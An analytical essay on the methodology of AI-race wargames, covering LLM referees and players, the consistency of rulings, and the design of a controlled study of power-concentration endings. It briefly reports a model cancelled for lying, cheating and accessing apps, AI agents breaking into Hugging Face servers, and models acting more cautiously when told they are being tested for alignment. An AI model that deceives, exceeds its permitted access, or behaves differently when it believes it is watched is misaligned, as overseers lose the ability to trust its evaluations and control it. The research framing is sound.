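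OpenAI's decision shows that a leading company will sometimes give up a release after bad test results, but not that one would do so when the release could decide who controls the future. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before. The company therefore still had new products to sell, whereas a team in the last turn of Intelligence Rising has nothing else to deploy and expects a rival to go ahead.

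Another weakness of both comparisons is that someone chose them afterwards. The facilitators list 12 clusters of recurring behaviour, and 2026 was full of AI news, so it would be odd if nothing matched. Organisers could make a fairer test by publishing predictions in advance. For example, they might predict that a company will fund safety research only once it is close to deployment, and say what evidence would count against this.

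### When a language model is the referee

Language models could run far more sessions, without fatigue or missing forms. But a model acting as referee still influences the outcome. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how much rulings change when the players' actions and the dice rolls stay the same.

The test used nine scripted games about the July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Players had taken 378 actions and stated each one's chance of success. The referee turned that chance into a target for a 20-sided die. One player claimed a 60% chance, and the die showed 10. The written rules set the target at 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro decided instead, it set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

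Epstein then had models rule on the same actions again. When a model set the target freely, it changed 14% to 16% of its own results the second time. When it started from the number in the rules and adjusted from there, it changed only 3% to 6%. Replacing Anthropic's Opus 5 with Gemini raised the share of changed results by about 3 percentage points, but nine games are too few to be sure of a difference that small. The referee's freedom therefore seems to matter more than which of these models is the referee.

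A panel of four models reversed 40 of the 378 results that the written rules had produced, but the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279, because 24 failures became successes and 16 successes became failures. An organiser who checked only the totals would think that the panel and the rules agreed, even though many players would have had quite different games.

Endings in which power is concentrated are a particular worry because they often depend on one or two rulings. One of the exercise's published findings, that the next generation of AI agents resumed its predecessors' work, depended on just 15 rulings across the nine games. It held in six games under the written rules and in all nine under the panel, and the result changed whenever a model judged the games a second time. Another finding, about a condition placed on future agents, depended on 190 rulings and hardly changed.

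The invented attempt to nationalise Alphabet is more like the fragile finding, because a facilitator who skipped the roll for Congress could easily have handed control to the other side.

Epstein had no human referees to compare with the models, so we don't know whether people would be more consistent. The test also kept later actions fixed, whereas real players would have responded to a changed ruling. Epstein works with the Long Game Project, which made the exercise. The main lesson, which Epstein cites from older wargaming practice, is that a referee is a dominant player and that organisers should study referees' decisions as closely as everyone else's.

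### When language models are the players

Language models can also play the leaders. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) planned 3,840 games of a dispute over Greenland, played by eight models. If games by the same model had a correlation of 0.1, again an invented figure, the 3,840 games would provide about as much information as 79 independent ones. The study also had no human players for comparison, and the paper proposes adding policy students or experts who would play the same roles and choose from the same eight actions.

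In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six models with graduate students in four crisis simulations, including one about Taiwan, giving both the same briefings and options. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students about 17% to 33% of the time.

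This result may be less bad for the models than it sounds, because the students made roughly one decision for each choice, so we can't tell how often two groups of students would have agreed. The models' explanations were mostly about cooperation and stability, with little adversarial reasoning. If they reasoned the same way in an AI race game, they might attempt fewer power grabs than people do.

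By contrast, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were also highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Differences in models and tasks could explain the disagreement, so nobody can yet correct the results of an AI-run game by assuming that models are always too peaceful or too warlike.

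A model may also behave differently if it thinks it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models playing a national leader how willing they were to start a war. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered their average willingness from about 21 to 7 out of 100, and all 20 models became less willing. The probability of success had been the most important factor for 17 models, but with the added sentence, civilian casualties became the most important factor for 12. A model that recognises a wargame as a safety test might similarly refuse to join a coup that it would otherwise help with.

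A more basic problem is that models may leave out the people who carry out orders. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game about the Arctic in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and other senior officers. ChatGPT applied steady pressure and gave the allies difficult choices, but specialists on Russia found it too rational. Its plans never ran into the bottlenecks, corruption or bad information that trouble real Russian operations. It also made factual errors, such as offering Poland better terms on gas exports when Russia doesn't sell gas there.

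The game used an old model, ChatGPT 4.0, and its instructions rewarded caution, so a current model with a better prompt might do well. But if a model plays a president whose orders always go through, the president will probably succeed too often, which would badly distort a game about coups. In the Brennan Center's exercises, some of the main checks were generals who asked for legal advice and officials who worked slowly.

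### A study that would give a rate

Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a classification by Bartels (2020) that includes "alternative conditions" games, which compare how people decide in different circumstances. To learn how often a few actors end up in control, an organiser would need a game of this kind, with much less freedom to change the rules between sessions.

The organiser would publish definitions of each ending before the first session. For each game, someone would have to record who commanded the leading AI, who commanded the armed forces, and who could still refuse or stop them. Recording only that China "won" or that a company deployed RTAI isn't enough. Play would also have to continue for a few turns after deployment.

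Two coders who had not run the games would then classify each ending separately from the logs, without knowing what the study was comparing. They should report how far their agreement exceeds chance. If each coder labelled 20% of games as concentrated at random, they would agree about 68% of the time, so agreement on 85% of games would be only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

The organiser would change only one condition between games. For example, separate players could represent Congress, the courts and the military in half of the games, and the facilitator could decide how those institutions react in the other half. The organiser would assign groups to the two versions at random. Each facilitator would run both versions, so that one person's habits affected them equally. Another facilitator could later redo the rulings that decided each game and report how often the ending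 changed.

Finally, the organiser would list every session in advance and report all of them, including dull games and ones that ended early. Even under the Chatham House Rule, the organiser could publish one line about each game without naming any players.

The study would have to be large. If separate players for Congress and the rest cut concentrated endings from 40% to 20%, the organiser would need about 82 games of each version, or 164 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 23 games of each version, the organiser would have the same chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 20%. Even those 46 games are more than the Intelligence Rising record contains. RAND has run hundreds of its two-hour exercises, so 164 games are feasible, but its players would have to stay after giving their advice and find out what the president did with it.
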